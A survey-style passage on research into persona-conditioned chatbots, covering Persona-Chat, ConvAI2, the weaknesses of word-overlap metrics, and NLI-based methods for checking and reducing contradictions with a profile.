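The fall in engagingness could be random variation. Even if profiles had no effect, there would be roughly a one in ten chance that at least one of the eight comparisons would reach 2.5 standard errors. But another experiment by Zhang and colleagues makes the fall more believable. They tried to identify the human partner's profile from the model's messages alone, by checking whether the true profile matched those messages better than wrong ones did. The matching program erred 11% of the time when the model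 had no profile and 25% when it had one. The model without a profile evidently stayed closer to the human's interests, perhaps because it spent less time talking about itself.

Training on Persona-Chat affected raters' scores far more than the profile did. A key-value network trained on film subtitles scored 2.22 for engagingness, while the same type of network trained on Persona-Chat scored 3.88 without a profile. Persona-Chat had an advantage because its conversations, like those in the test, were between two strangers getting to know each other.

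### Personas mined from Reddit

Persona-Chat has few characters, and its workers were playing roles. In *Training Millions of Personalized Dialogue Agents*, Mazaré, Humeau and colleagues (2018) instead drew personas from comments on the discussion site Reddit. From each user, they kept sentences of 4 to 20 words that contained "I" or "my", a verb, and a noun, pronoun or adjective. This produced personas for 4.6 million users, with up to 100 sentences each. The method also keeps sentences like "I am feeling happy today", which describe a passing state rather than a lasting trait.

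The task was to find the true reply among 100 candidates. Adding the persona raised the score of a simple word-averaging model from 51.7% to 53.9%, of an LSTM from 63.1% to 66.3%, and of a transformer from 69.1% to 74.4%. Better models gained more, with the persona removing 5% of the word-averaging model's errors and 17% of the transformer's. This would be expected if the persona holds information that the conversation lacks, since even a stronger model cannot get it any other way.

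Mazaré and colleagues also ran the control that was missing from the speaker-vector experiments of 2016, by giving the transformer somebody else's information.

| Up to 100 sentences given to the transformer | Correct reply chosen |
|---|---|
| None | 69.1% |
| Random sentences by random users | 66.9% |
| Random sentences by the same user | 73.8% |
| Sentences by the same user that pass the rules | 74.4% |

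The gain depends on using sentences by the right person, since other people's sentences made the model worse. But random sentences by that person worked almost as well as statements containing "I" or "my". When Mazaré and colleagues used a classifier to select the sentences that looked most like Persona-Chat profiles, the score fell from 74.4% to 72.5%. The model apparently benefited more from a broad sample of the user's topics and habits of expression than from a list of facts about the user. Some of that sample may even have come from the same discussion as the test reply, because the researchers divided their examples between training and test sets at random, though they made sure that no persona contained the reply itself.

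Training on Reddit data also helped with reworded Persona-Chat profiles. Zhang and colleagues' network had picked the true reply 35.4% of the time with these profiles. A transformer trained only on Persona-Chat reached 42.1%, and one trained on Reddit first and then on Persona-Chat reached 60.7%. Much of the difficulty therefore came from the earlier models, which had seen too little text to learn that "seashore" and "beach" have similar meanings. Mazaré and colleagues give no score for this transformer without a profile, so it is unclear how much of the 60.7% depends on the profile and how much on better general knowledge of conversation.

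Mazaré and colleagues' examples show that the transformer could choose replies that matched a persona only roughly. Given "I was born in London" and asked where it came from, it chose "I'm from London, studying in Scotland." Given "I am a doctor", it chose a reply by a sleep and respiratory therapist. They did not have people rate the replies. They cite Zhang and colleagues for the finding that profiles increase engagement, but the ranking pair's ratings suggest the opposite.

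### A larger chatbot with and without its persona

Two years later, Roller, Dinan and colleagues (2020), in *Recipes for building an open-domain chatbot*, tested how a persona affects engagement with a much stronger model. They trained networks on 1.5 billion Reddit comments and then on four smaller collections of conversations, including the contest version of Persona-Chat. Their ranking models picked the true reply from 20 candidates 88.6% and 90.0% of the time on this version. Their main generative model had 2.7 billion parameters and received a two-sentence persona, for example one sentence about a son who plays football and one about a job designing video games.

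To compare two versions of their dialogue model cheaply, Roller and colleagues had each version talk to itself. The versions had the same training and differed only in whether they received personas during the conversation. Raters read one conversation from each version and answered "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" The version with a persona won 53% of about 140 comparisons. The standard error is about 4 percentage points, so a 3-point lead over an even split could easily be chance. A true preference of 53% would need about 1,100 comparisons to stand two standard errors from an even split.

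The same test easily detected the effects of other changes. Requiring replies of at least 20 tokens won 83% to 17% against no minimum. Training on the four conversation collections won 60% to 40% against training on Reddit alone. As in the 2018 ratings, learning from conversations like those in Persona-Chat made a chatbot more appealing, but giving it a particular profile made no clear difference.

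The question put to the raters was a poor test of whether a persona serves its purpose. Roller and colleagues observed that their chatbots tended to copy the other speaker, for example by claiming to have a dog too when the user mentioned one. Some users find such agreement engaging, and a rater who doesn't know the persona can't tell if this contradicts it. They suggest asking raters whether the chatbot is following its persona. They also doubt that two sentences are enough, since a persona would need much more detail to answer every question a user might ask.

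### Positive and negative profiles

Large language models can follow a profile without special training, and researchers still use the Persona-Chat sentences to study how they do it. In *Exploring Persona Sentiment Sensitivity in Personalized Dialogue Generation*, Jun and Lee (2025) asked whether the tone of the sentences matters. They used a classifier to sort the contest's profile sentences into 2,691 clearly positive, 1,006 clearly negative and 2,429 in between. They then combined the sentences into new profiles, using a second classifier to avoid conflicts within a profile. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each wrote conversations between pairs of characters, producing about 58,000 usable dialogues.

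A third classifier compared every message with every line of the speaker's profile and judged whether the message supported the line, contradicted it or did neither. The contradiction rate is the share of contradictions among the messages that either supported or contradicted a line. Jun and Lee later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, which was one of OpenAI's leading models at the time.

| Model | Original profiles | Two negative profiles | Two positive profiles |
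|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 14.7% | 9.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 15.3% | 13.5% | 8.8% |
| Ministral 8B | 10.6% | 9.9% | 5.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16.1% | 13.6% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4o | 7.9% | 11.1% | 4.1% |

Positive profiles led to the fewest contradictions in all five models. Jun and Lee say that models overemphasize negative profiles, often mentioning and contradicting them. The table only partly supports this, because in three of the five models the original profiles led to more contradictions than the negative ones. Positive profiles seem unusually easy to stay consistent with, rather than negative ones unusually hard.

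Three people also rated 40 Qwen dialogues for each kind of profile on a scale from 1 to 3. Average consistency was 2.36 for original profiles, 2.40 for negative ones and 2.51 for positive ones. Jun and Lee don't report how much the ratings varied. If the standard deviation between dialogues was half a point, the difference between negative and positive profiles would be about one standard error.

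One possible cause is that the models write conversations that are more cheerful than the profiles. GPT-4o scored sentiment from 1 (negative) to 5 (positive), and negative profiles averaged 1.71 while the conversations written from them averaged 2.67. The average rose from 3.06 to 4.09 for neutral profiles, but only from 4.25 to 4.52 for positive ones. Jun and Lee attribute the models' sensitivity to tone mainly to a shortage of negative text in the training data, and they see the rise in sentiment as a sign that training on human preferences also contributes. They didn't test either explanation by comparing models before and after preference training. The classifier may also make more mistakes on negative lines, many of which contain a "not".

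In these experiments, a single prompt contained both profiles, and the model wrote both sides of the conversation. Jun and Lee then had two smaller models write one message at a time, seeing only the current speaker's profile. With ordinary profiles, the contradiction rate fell from 15.0% to 7.9% for Llama 3.2 3B and from 11.7% to 10.5% for Qwen 2.5 3B. Placing neutral and negative lines first and adding an instruction to take care over them lowered the rates further, to 6.1% and 7.5%. These two changes also raised human raters' average consistency score from 1.80 to 2.27 on the three-point scale, while coherence stayed almost the same.

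## The ConvAI2 contest, where automatic scores and people disagreed

ConvAI2, the Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge, was a 2018 contest for chatbots that play a character described in a profile. Researchers from Facebook, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and several other institutions ran it for NeurIPS and built its dataset on Persona-Chat. Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues (2019) report in *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* that one team won on every automatic measure, but human evaluators ranked a different team first.

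### The two rounds

The organizers scored the 23 entries on 100 new profiles and about 1,000 new conversations, which crowdworkers wrote and the teams never saw. They computed perplexity, hits@1 with 20 candidates, and F1, then ranked each team by its best placing on any of the three. A team could therefore qualify on a single measure, as Little Baby did with a system that only selects existing messages.

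The top seven teams qualified for the second round, and six took part. Mechanical Turk workers each received a profile and chatted with a model for four to six turns. To measure engagingness, the organizers then asked them "How much did you enjoy talking to this user?" on a scale from 1 to 4. The workers also took the same persona-detection test as in the Persona-Chat study. Each model received 100 ratings, which the organizers adjusted because some raters are harsher than others.

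| System | Perplexity | Hits@1 (%) | F1 (%) | Engagingness (1–4) | Persona detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost in Conversation | – | 17.1 | 17.77 | 3.11 | 0.90 |
| Hugging Face | 16.28 | 80.7 | 19.5 | 2.68 | 0.98 |
| Little Baby | – | 64.8 | – | 2.44 | 0.79 |
| Mohd Shadab Alam | 29.94 | 13.8 | 16.91 | 2.33 | 0.93 |
| Happy Minions | 29.01 | – | 16.01 | 1.92 | 0.46 |
| ADAPT Centre | 31.4 | – | 18.39 | 1.60 | 0.93 |
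| Organizers' key-value memory baseline | – | 55.2 | 11.9 | 2.44 | 0.76 |
| Human | – | – | – | 3.48 | 0.96 |

*TransferTransfo* (Wolf, Sanh and colleagues, 2019) describes the entry by Hugging Face, an AI company. The team started from a transformer that OpenAI had trained on about 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it further on Persona-Chat to predict the words of the true reply and to tell that reply apart from a few random ones. Perplexity and hits@1 measure almost exactly these two skills, which helps explain the scores. Lost in Conversation also built on OpenAI's network, but added Reddit comments and everyday dialogues to the training data.

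The raters' preference for Lost in Conversation was probably not due to chance. Dinan and colleagues call its lead statistically significant. Two more annotators, who rated a sample of the chats without knowing which model was which, also preferred it, by 2.78 to 2.47 and by 2.71 to 2.00.

Of the three measures, F1 was the worst predictor of engagingness. ADAPT Centre came second on F1 but last in human ratings, while the organizers' baseline had an F1 of only 11.9 but tied for third in human ratings. Hits@1 ranked the systems in the same order as people did, except for Lost in Conversation. Among the four finalists with a perplexity score, the one with the lowest perplexity had the highest human rating, and the one with the highest perplexity had the lowest. There are too few systems to estimate a correlation.

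### What the automatic measures missed

Dinan and colleagues first looked for an explanation in simple statistics of the chats, but Hugging Face's model, which lost, did better on several of them. It repeated itself less than Lost in Conversation's model, and 97% of its replies were unique, against 86%. The annotators' comments were more useful, because a common complaint was that the model asked too many questions. In its 100 chats, it opened a reply with a question word such as "what" or "how" 107 times, compared with 12 times for humans.

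None of the three measures can detect this habit, because each tests one reply at a time, following a conversation between two people. A question is an acceptable reply to most messages, so a model can ask one at every turn without losing many points. The measures also can't detect whether a model repeats or contradicts its own earlier replies, because the test conversations never include them.

Dinan and colleagues present the diagnosis as tentative, and nobody asked people to rate the same model with fewer questions. The questions may also have been bad. In one printed chat, the model asks "what is your favorite rock? mine is rock." and later asks about pets twice in one message.

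Persona detection was no better a guide to quality. Workers recognized the profile of ADAPT Centre's model 93% of the time but gave it 1.6 for engagingness. Its replies included "i love scuba diving yesterday." Hugging Face's model reached 98% on detection, slightly above the score for humans. Dinan and colleagues often saw models repeat profile sentences almost word for word, which reveals the profile without improving the conversation. The rules forbade direct copying, and Wolf and colleagues used a filter to prevent it. They also found that making their program's replies stick more closely to the profile made the dialogue less varied.

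Human ratings can be unreliable too. The organizers had volunteers chat with the models on Facebook Messenger and Telegram, but discarded all the results because many of the chats were senseless or offensive. One volunteer gave the top score to a chat in which they had mostly typed "Bye".

### A meaningless sentence with the best F1

During the contest, the organizers found that a program could beat every entrant on F1 by always replying "i am you to do and your is like". They had made the reply from frequent words in the training data. It scored 19.6 on the hidden test, just above Hugging Face's 19.5.

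If the chatbot's reply has a words, the recorded reply has b words, and they share s words, then

F1 = 2s / (a + b).

The fixed sentence has nine words, so two matches with an 11-word reply give it an F1 score of 4/20, or 20%. Suppose someone asks about hobbies and the recorded reply is "I like to ski, do you?" The fixed sentence shares five of the six words and scores 10/15, or 67%. "Painting, mostly" is a good answer but scores zero. F1 ignores word order and counts "to" as much as "ski". A real reply has to be about something specific, and its most informative words match nothing if the recorded reply is about something else. It is harder to score well this way on BLEU, which also counts matching runs of words.

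### Word overlap compared with human ratings

Two years before the contest, Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016) warned against overlap scores in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a collection of technical chats about the Ubuntu operating system. Each conversation came with five possible replies: one written by a person for the study, three chosen or generated by different programs, and one drawn at random. Twenty-five volunteers from a computer science department rated how well each reply fitted, from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues dropped two volunteers whose ratings agreed poorly with the others'.

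They then computed rank correlations between the scores and the ratings. A correlation of 1 means both put the replies in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

| Score | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU, runs of up to two words | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU, runs of up to four words | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR, which also matches synonyms | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L, longest shared sequence of words | 0.12 | 0.05 |
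| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

On Ubuntu, no automatic score had a statistically significant correlation with human ratings. On Twitter, removing punctuation and very common words lowered the correlation between two-word BLEU and human ratings from 0.36 to 0.20, so some of the agreement came from words with little meaning. BLEU also gave lower scores to replies whose length differed from the reference by six words or more, although people rated these replies about as highly as the others.

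These correlations are for single replies, each compared with one reference. Averaging over thousands of replies can cancel out random errors, so even a weakly correlated score might rank two chatbots correctly. But averaging doesn't remove systematic errors, such as the advantage F1 gives to common words.

### Changing one habit at a time

*What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019) directly tested which habits people like or dislike in a chatbot. It used two methods to control four habits of an LSTM trained on 2.5 million Twitter exchanges and then on Persona-Chat.

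Weighted decoding leaves the trained network alone and changes how the program chooses words. For each candidate word w, the program computes

score(w) = log p(w) + Σ kᵢfᵢ(w),

where each fᵢ measures some property of the word and kᵢ sets how strongly to favor or avoid it. Conditional training instead labels every training reply with a category and learns a vector for each category. The decoder receives this vector at every word, much as it received the speaker's vector in the 2016 model.

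- **Repetition:** Weighted decoding penalized any word that would complete a two-word sequence from the chatbot's earlier messages, and banned content words it had already used. Before this, 47% of its two-word sequences were repeats of this kind, compared with 5% in human conversations. Afterwards the figure was below 1%.
- **Specificity:** See and colleagues measured a word's rarity as log(R/c), rescaled to run from 0 to 1, where R is the number of replies in the data and c the number that contain the word. Favoring rare words made replies more specific, but at high weights the output became gibberish. Conditional training was safer but had a smaller effect.
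- **Relatedness:** The program favored words whose vectors were close to the vector of the partner's last message. Asked about going for coffee, the uncontrolled chatbot answered "I do, when I am not playing the piano." A moderate weight produced "I do, usually at starbucks", and a high one produced a list of drinks.
- **Questions:** Conditional training used 11 categories, numbered 0 to 10. In category 7, for example, 70% of the training replies contained a question mark. The network learned to ask questions at roughly the chosen rate while still deciding when to ask them.

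More than 100 crowdworkers rated each of 28 versions of the chatbot. Every worker chatted for six turns and then answered eight questions about the quality of the conversation. Other workers chatted with a human for comparison. The table gives some of the scores, which are on scales from 1 to 4 and are adjusted for harsh and lenient raters.

| Version | Engagingness | Interestingness | Making sense | Humanness |
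|---|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 2.29 | 2.29 | 3.35 | 1.71 |
| Repetition control | 2.82 | 2.84 | 3.58 | 2.40 |
| Repetition control, more specific | 2.96 | 2.94 | 3.54 | 2.44 |
| Repetition control, more questions | 2.99 | 2.92 | 3.47 | 2.35 |
| Stricter repetition control | 2.97 | 2.88 | 3.70 | 2.62 |
| Stricter repetition control, more related | 2.83 | 2.80 | 3.41 | 2.40 |
| Human | 3.04 | 2.92 | 3.68 | 3.35 |

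Repetition control had by far the largest effect, raising engagingness by 0.53, more than three times the uncertainty of the difference. Perplexity could not have shown this gain because it depends only on the network's probabilities, which weighted decoding doesn't change.

The evidence for the other controls is weaker. Greater specificity added 0.14 to engagingness and more questions added 0.17, each about one standard deviation of the difference. A stricter version of repetition control, which also stopped the chatbot from copying its partner's phrases, did as well without the specificity or question controls. Making replies more related to the partner's message lowered the scores, although See and colleagues had judged those replies more responsive when they chose the setting. They suspect that the crowdworkers minded slightly odd replies more than the researchers did, and minded generic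 ones less.

The results for questions fit poorly with the ConvAI2 diagnosis that Hugging Face's model asked too many. The most engaging version asked a question in 66% of its messages, compared with 29% for people playing the Persona-Chat characters. Even when the chatbot asked one in nearly every message, only 12% of raters said it asked too many. See and colleagues point out that the task tells people to get to know each other, so raters may have tolerated more questions than in ordinary life. But the raters in ConvAI2 had the same task. It seems more likely that repeated or irrelevant questions hurt the Hugging Face model's ratings than that the number alone did.

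When it asked more questions, the chatbot almost matched humans on engagingness (2.99 against 3.04) but was far behind on humanness (2.35 against 3.35). The engagingness question asked workers how much they enjoyed the chat, while the humanness question asked whether their partner was a bot. See and colleagues conclude that a chatbot can be enjoyable without seeming human. The human engagingness score is also easy to match, since it comes from short chats between strangers playing assigned characters. See and colleagues suspect that workers who rated interestingness were partly rating the task, and the same may be true of engagingness.

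Side-by-side comparisons showed differences that the ratings did not. The more specific version in the table scored only 0.10 higher on interestingness than the version with repetition control alone, but when workers read one chat from each, 75.5% found the specific version more interesting.

In *ACUTE-EVAL*, Li, Weston and Roller (2019) applied the same approach to the ConvAI2 chats and asked readers which speaker they would prefer for a long conversation. Lost in Conversation beat Hugging Face by only 54% to 46%. If readers had shared the tastes of the people in the chats, the 0.43-point gap in the ratings would correspond to a win of about 63%, assuming a standard deviation of 0.9 as in See and colleagues' data. When each model chatted with itself instead, Lost in Conversation's lead grew to 81% to 19%, because Hugging Face's model quickly broke down.

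### LAPDOG and its retrieved stories

LAPDOG, a 2023 system, tries to enrich a short profile by retrieving a related story and giving it to the dialogue model. Its developers trained and evaluated it with overlap scores, and reported that it outperformed a model without stories. Zhang and Traum (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, found that the original program had left out some messages from the ConvAI2 conversations and assigned others to the wrong speaker.

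Zhang and Traum reproduced LAPDOG's advantage using the damaged conversations, then retrained both models on the full conversations. Two people and two language models rated the replies to 20 of the test dialogues on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Model, trained on full conversations | F1 (%) | BLEU | ROUGE-L | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without stories | 17.23 | 8.03 | 19.75 | 2.71 |
| LAPDOG | 18.06 | 6.56 | 19.27 | 2.43 |

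LAPDOG kept a small lead on F1 but fell behind on the other two overlap scores. The difference in ratings is not statistically significant, so the experiment leaves little evidence that the stories help, but it doesn't show that they do harm. The recorded human replies scored 3.96, far above both models.

LAPDOG retrieved some stories that clearly didn't suit the profile. For a third grader who loves Disney World, it retrieved a story about an adult who got a customer service job at Disney. It also brought up profile facts abruptly. In a conversation about working as an electrician in Texas, it generated a reply describing itself as a recluse who builds robots.

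A reply can contradict the reference and still get a high overlap score. In Zhang and Traum's example, the reference is "Yes, I love going to Disney World every year", and a reply that only changes "Yes" to "No" still has an F1 of 89%. In their data, the two raters' scores correlated at 0.56 with each other, but at only 0.07 and 0.17 with F1. With just 40 replies, each of these correlations could easily be off by 0.3, so they are compatible with the weak correlations Liu and colleagues found on Twitter.

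### The case for automatic scores

Researchers still use overlap scores to evaluate persona-conditioned replies. *HyPE* (2026), which introduces a new way to encode profiles, reports BLEU, ROUGE-L and METEOR alongside ratings by GPT-4o. Overlap scores take almost no effort to compute, and anyone can reproduce them. Dinan and colleagues say it would have been very difficult to choose finalists for the human round without automatic measures. They also argue that developers need such measures to train models before people talk to them.

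BLEU can even work well as a training target. *BLEUBERI* (Chang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 889 requests to chatbots, each with two answers and a user's preference between them. With five reference answers written by language models, BLEU matched the user's preference 74.2% of the time, compared with 65.1% for always choosing the longer answer. Two reward models, which are networks trained on human preferences, reached 76.7% and 77.6%. But the references have to be good, because BLEU's agreement with users fell to 60.9% with a single reference written by a weak model.

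Chang and colleagues then trained a model with 7 billion parameters to produce answers with high BLEU scores. Its average score on four tests of instruction following rose from 34.3 to 44.6, close to the 45.9 it reached when they trained it with a reward model. Computing BLEU was up to 48 times faster than running the reward model.

This success may not carry over to persona chat, because good replies to "What do you do for fun?" need not share any words, whereas good answers about the world's population in 2000 all have to include a figure near 6.1 billion. *Towards Proactive Personalization through Profile Customization for Individual Users in Dialogues* (2025) reports that in personalized dialogue, training with a model judge's scores beat training with BLEU by 31.9% on one benchmark.

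Low correlations may also make simple scores look worse than they are. Jangra and de Wynter (2026), in *Fantastic Metrics and How to Find Them*, argue that correlation is a poor way to evaluate measures because it is sensitive to ties and to ratings that cluster at one end of the scale. They tested 32 measures on texts that language models had rewritten in another writer's style, in 10 languages. They used part of the human ratings to learn how each measure's output translates into a rating, then checked the predictions on the rest. After this calibration, simple string comparisons and measures based on text vectors predicted human ratings of style at least as well as the strongest language models used as judges. However, calibration requires human ratings for the task at hand, which removes some of the cost advantage, and no single measure worked well for every language and quality.

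## Checking replies for contradictions with the persona

Changing "Yes" to "No" reverses the meaning of a reply but hardly affects its word-overlap score, so a program has to compare meanings to check whether a reply fits a profile. Researchers usually treat this as natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding whether one sentence entails, contradicts or is neutral to another. "I have a dog" entails "I have a pet", because the second sentence must be true if the first is. "I have a dog" contradicts "I have no pets" and is neutral to "I like swimming", which may or may not be true of a dog owner. Order matters for entailment, since "I have a pet" doesn't entail "I have a dog".

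### Dialogue NLI and reranking

Welleck, Weston and colleagues (2018), in *Dialogue Natural Language Inference*, built a dataset of about 343,000 labelled sentence pairs from Persona-Chat. Labelling every pair by hand would have been slow, so Mechanical Turk workers instead summarized each of 10,832 profile sentences as a triple, such as (I, have pet, dog). A program then looked at messages by characters with that sentence in their profile. It attached the triple to a message that contained its last item ("dog") or closely resembled the sentence. Rules turned the triples into labels:

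- **Entailment:** the two sentences share a triple.
- **Contradiction:** the triples have opposite relations (liking and disliking), incompatible values (short and tall) or different numbers (three sisters and four sisters).
- **Neutral:** one sentence has no triple, as with "how are you today?", or the two triples describe independent facts, such as owning a car and owning a pet.

Welleck and colleagues also count two statements as a contradiction if the same person is unlikely to make both, so "I'm a lawyer" contradicts "I'm a doctor" even though somebody could be both. The rules also mislabel some pairs. When three people labelled each of the 16,500 test pairs, at least two agreed with the rule-based label on only 75% of them. The training pairs presumably contain similar errors.

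The best classifier trained on this data was right on 88% of all test pairs and 92% of those that people had confirmed. Welleck and colleagues used it to rerank the replies of the key-value memory network from the Persona-Chat study:

new score = s − λ(s₁ − sₖ)c.

Here s is the dialogue model's score for a candidate reply, and s₁ and sₖ are its scores for the first and k-th candidates. If the candidate contradicts any profile line, c is the classifier's highest confidence in a contradiction; otherwise c is 0. With λ = 1 and k = 10, a top-ranked candidate with c = 1 drops to tenth place.

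In one example, the profile includes "i love country music", but the dialogue model's two highest-scoring candidates are "yes. i do not like country though" (0.261) and "i hate country music. you?" (0.203). The classifier flags both as contradictions with near-total confidence. The third candidate, "do you like country music?" (0.185), then moves to the top, ahead of "i really like country" (0.149). This reply doesn't contradict the profile, but it reveals nothing about the character.

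In a larger test, Welleck and colleagues gave the model 31 candidate replies at a time: the true one, 10 that supported the same profile fact, 10 that contradicted it and 10 random ones.

| Top-ranked reply, before → after reranking | Possessions | Likes | Attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the profile | 32.5% → 9.0% | 17.6% → 4.1% | 8.0% → 5.7% |
| Supports the profile | 55.2% → 74.6% | 77.9% → 90.6% | 87.5% → 88.6% |
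| Is the true reply | 30.2% → 37.3% | 16.9% → 18.7% | 35.2% → 36.4% |

For possessions, contradictions fell by 23.5 points and replies that expressed the profile rose by 19.4, so most of the lost contradictions were replaced by such replies. But a third of the candidates had been chosen because they expressed the profile, and an ordinary list may contain few like them. The test also favors the classifier, because its training labels and the test labels came from the same kind of triples.

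People who chatted with the two versions saw a smaller change. They marked 25% of messages as contradictory without reranking and 16% with it, while the share of messages consistent with the persona rose from 27% to 35%. These figures come from 100 conversations per version and are adjusted for harsh and lenient raters. Each is uncertain by 6 to 8 points, so neither difference reaches one standard deviation when the uncertainties of the two figures are combined. The raters also counted contradictions with the model's own earlier messages, which the reranker didn't check.

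### Training a model to avoid contradictions

A filter can't help when every candidate is bad, and it doesn't make the dialogue model any less likely to produce contradictions. Li, Roller and colleagues (2019) report in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training* that, after the line "I do not like running though", their transformer assigned "I love running" a perplexity of 25.5 and "I despise running" 29.9, which means the contradiction was more probable. This is probably because contradictions often repeat most of the words in the earlier sentence.

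Unlikelihood training keeps the usual penalty for giving low probability to the words of human replies. It adds a penalty of −log(1 − p) for each word of a reply the model should avoid, where p is the probability the model gave that word. With natural logarithms, the added penalty is 2.3 when p is 0.9 and 0.1 when p is 0.1. Li, Roller and colleagues used the contradicting pairs in Dialogue NLI as examples of replies to avoid, and the entailing and neutral pairs as examples of good replies.

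They then tested which of two replies the model rated as more probable. Before the extra training, it rated a neutral reply above a contradicting one in only 18% of cases, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Afterwards it did so in 78%. With full conversations as context, the figure rose from 37% to 70%. The extra training raised perplexity on the ConvAI2 data only from 11.4 to 11.9.

These tests use sentences that people had already written, so they don't measure how often the model's own replies contradict its profile. Li, Roller and colleagues used human ratings in their experiments on repetition and word choice, but not in the one on contradictions.

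### Score Before You Speak

Unlikelihood training needs bad replies and treats them all as equally bad. *Score Before You Speak* (Saggar, Darling and colleagues, 2025) generates imperfect replies automatically and grades them. The program hides one noun in a human reply and has a language model fill the gap without access to the profile or the conversation. Some new replies contradict the profile, while others are harmless paraphrases. The program therefore scores each one by how closely its meaning matches the original, using BERTScore, which compares vectors for the words in their context. Original replies get a score of 1.0.

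During training, the dialogue model takes the profile, the conversation and the score as input, and learns to predict the reply that received that score. In use, the program always sets the score to 1.0. The method needs no special loss, and no second model to generate replies.

This increased Persona-Chat's training examples from 65,719 to 189,294 and ConvAI2's from 131,438 to 373,545. Saggar and colleagues trained DialoGPT (117 million parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on the expanded data and compared them with the same models trained on the original data alone. They measured consistency with C, a score from *Personalizing Dialogue Agents via Meta-Learning* (2019). C goes up by 1 for each profile line the reply supports and down by 1 for each line it contradicts, as judged by an NLI classifier.

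| Model and test data | C | BLEU, single words | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT, Persona-Chat | 56.2 → 66.6 | 20.7 → 23.7 | 13.1 → 11.9 |
| DialoGPT, ConvAI2 | 60.8 → 70.6 | 18.0 → 22.1 | 13.3 → 14.0 |
| Llama 3.1, Persona-Chat | 57.9 → 64.5 | 23.9 → 26.3 | 6.7 → 6.9 |
| Llama 3.1, ConvAI2 | 64.1 → 73.1 | 21.6 → 25.2 | 6.6 → 7.0 |

The score in the input is essential. When Saggar and colleagues trained Llama on the same enlarged Persona-Chat data without the score, C fell to 43.2, compared with 57.9 on the original data. The model had learned from corrupted replies that nothing marked as worse.

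Quality seems to drop sharply just below a requested score of 1.0 and then level off, although they describe a smooth correspondence between score and quality. Asking DialoGPT for a reply with a score of 0.95 instead of 1.0 lowered C from 66.6 to 54.2 on Persona-Chat, and asking for 0.75 lowered it only to 51.1. Since all the human replies have a score of exactly 1.0, the model may mainly have learned to tell human replies from altered ones.

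Four people rated 100 samples from each version. They scored persona consistency as 1 if the reply contradicted the persona, 3 if it reflected the persona, and 2 if it did neither. The average rose from 2.58 to 2.86 with the new method, a statistically significant increase. Subtracting 2 from the average gives the share of ratings that found the persona reflected minus the share that found it contradicted. This difference rose from 58 to 86 percentage points, so at least 86% of the ratings for the new method found the persona reflected in the reply. Coherence with the conversation also improved, from 2.35 to 2.61, which suggests that the model wasn't just inserting profile facts at random.

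### MoCoRP

In *MoCoRP*, Lee, Choi and Lee (2025) give the dialogue model an estimate of how each profile line relates to the reply it is about to write. They first trained a classifier on Dialogue NLI and ran it on the human replies in ConvAI2. It labelled 84% of the pairs of profile line and reply as neutral, 14% as entailment and 2% as contradiction. A model trained on this data therefore gets few examples of a reply that uses any given line.

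Their main system builds on BART, a transformer with an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the reply. The encoder reads a marker before each profile line, and a small added layer turns the hidden state at that marker into three scores, for entailment, neutrality and contradiction. In training, the classifier reads the same line together with the true reply and produces its own three scores. After converting both sets to probabilities, P from the classifier and Q from BART, the program adds a penalty of

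Σ P log(P/Q),

which is zero when they match. BART then converts its predicted scores into one vector per line, averages the vectors and adds the result to the input that starts the reply. The average carries no record of which line is relevant, though the decoder can still read the lines themselves.

In use, BART has no true reply to draw on and relies on its own predictions. It makes these from the profile and the conversation, so any gain has to come from using the information it already has better.

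The gains are small. On ConvAI2, C rose from 15.0 for ordinary BART to 16.0, while F1 went from 22.4 to 22.5 and hits@1 from 90.5% to 90.7%. On MPChat, a collection of Reddit conversations, C rose only from 33.1 to 33.3, although the model picked the true reply out of 100 candidates slightly more often (70.2% against 68.9%). The same classifier guided the training and computed C, so part of the gain may come from fitting the classifier's biases. Saggar and colleagues trained with scores based on text similarity, so C is a more independent test of their method.

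For large language models, Lee and colleagues used two passes. One model drafts a reply, the classifier labels how each profile line relates to the draft, and a second model writes the final reply with these labels in its prompt. C rose from 17.4 for the drafts to 17.8 for the final replies with Llama 3, stayed at 18.6 with Mistral, and fell from 21.2 to 20.7 with Qwen2. Preference training, which taught the models to favor the true reply over a random one, had a larger effect than the labels. It had already raised the drafting model's C from 16.5 to 17.4 with Llama 3 and from 18.8 to 21.2 with Qwen2. No people rated the MoCoRP replies.

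### Empty replies pass the test

A reply that doesn't mention the persona can't contradict it, so a chatbot that always answered "I don't know" would have a contradiction rate of zero. Subtracting contradictions from supporting replies, as C does, only partly solves this. Suppose that out of 100 replies, 40 support the persona, 10 contradict it and 50 do neither, for a net score of 30. A more cautious version of the model that supports the persona in 32 replies and never contradicts it would score 32, even though 68 of its replies do neither.

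Jun and Lee's contradiction rate leaves out neutral messages, so a model that mentioned its profile once in 100 messages, and got it right, would have a perfect score. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (2025) has a similar gap. It scores a reply sentence by sentence for a personality trait and drops any sentence with too little information about personality, so filler sentences don't lower the score.

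*PersonaCUABench* (2026) shows that a model can express little of its persona even when it rarely contradicts it. In this benchmark, language models play users with different profiles who ask a computer-using agent for help. A model judge found a contradiction with the profile in only 11.1% of runs, but on average the simulated users clearly expressed only 15.4% of their 11 profile dimensions, or fewer than two. In 95% of judgments, nothing in their messages reflected the accessibility part of the profile.

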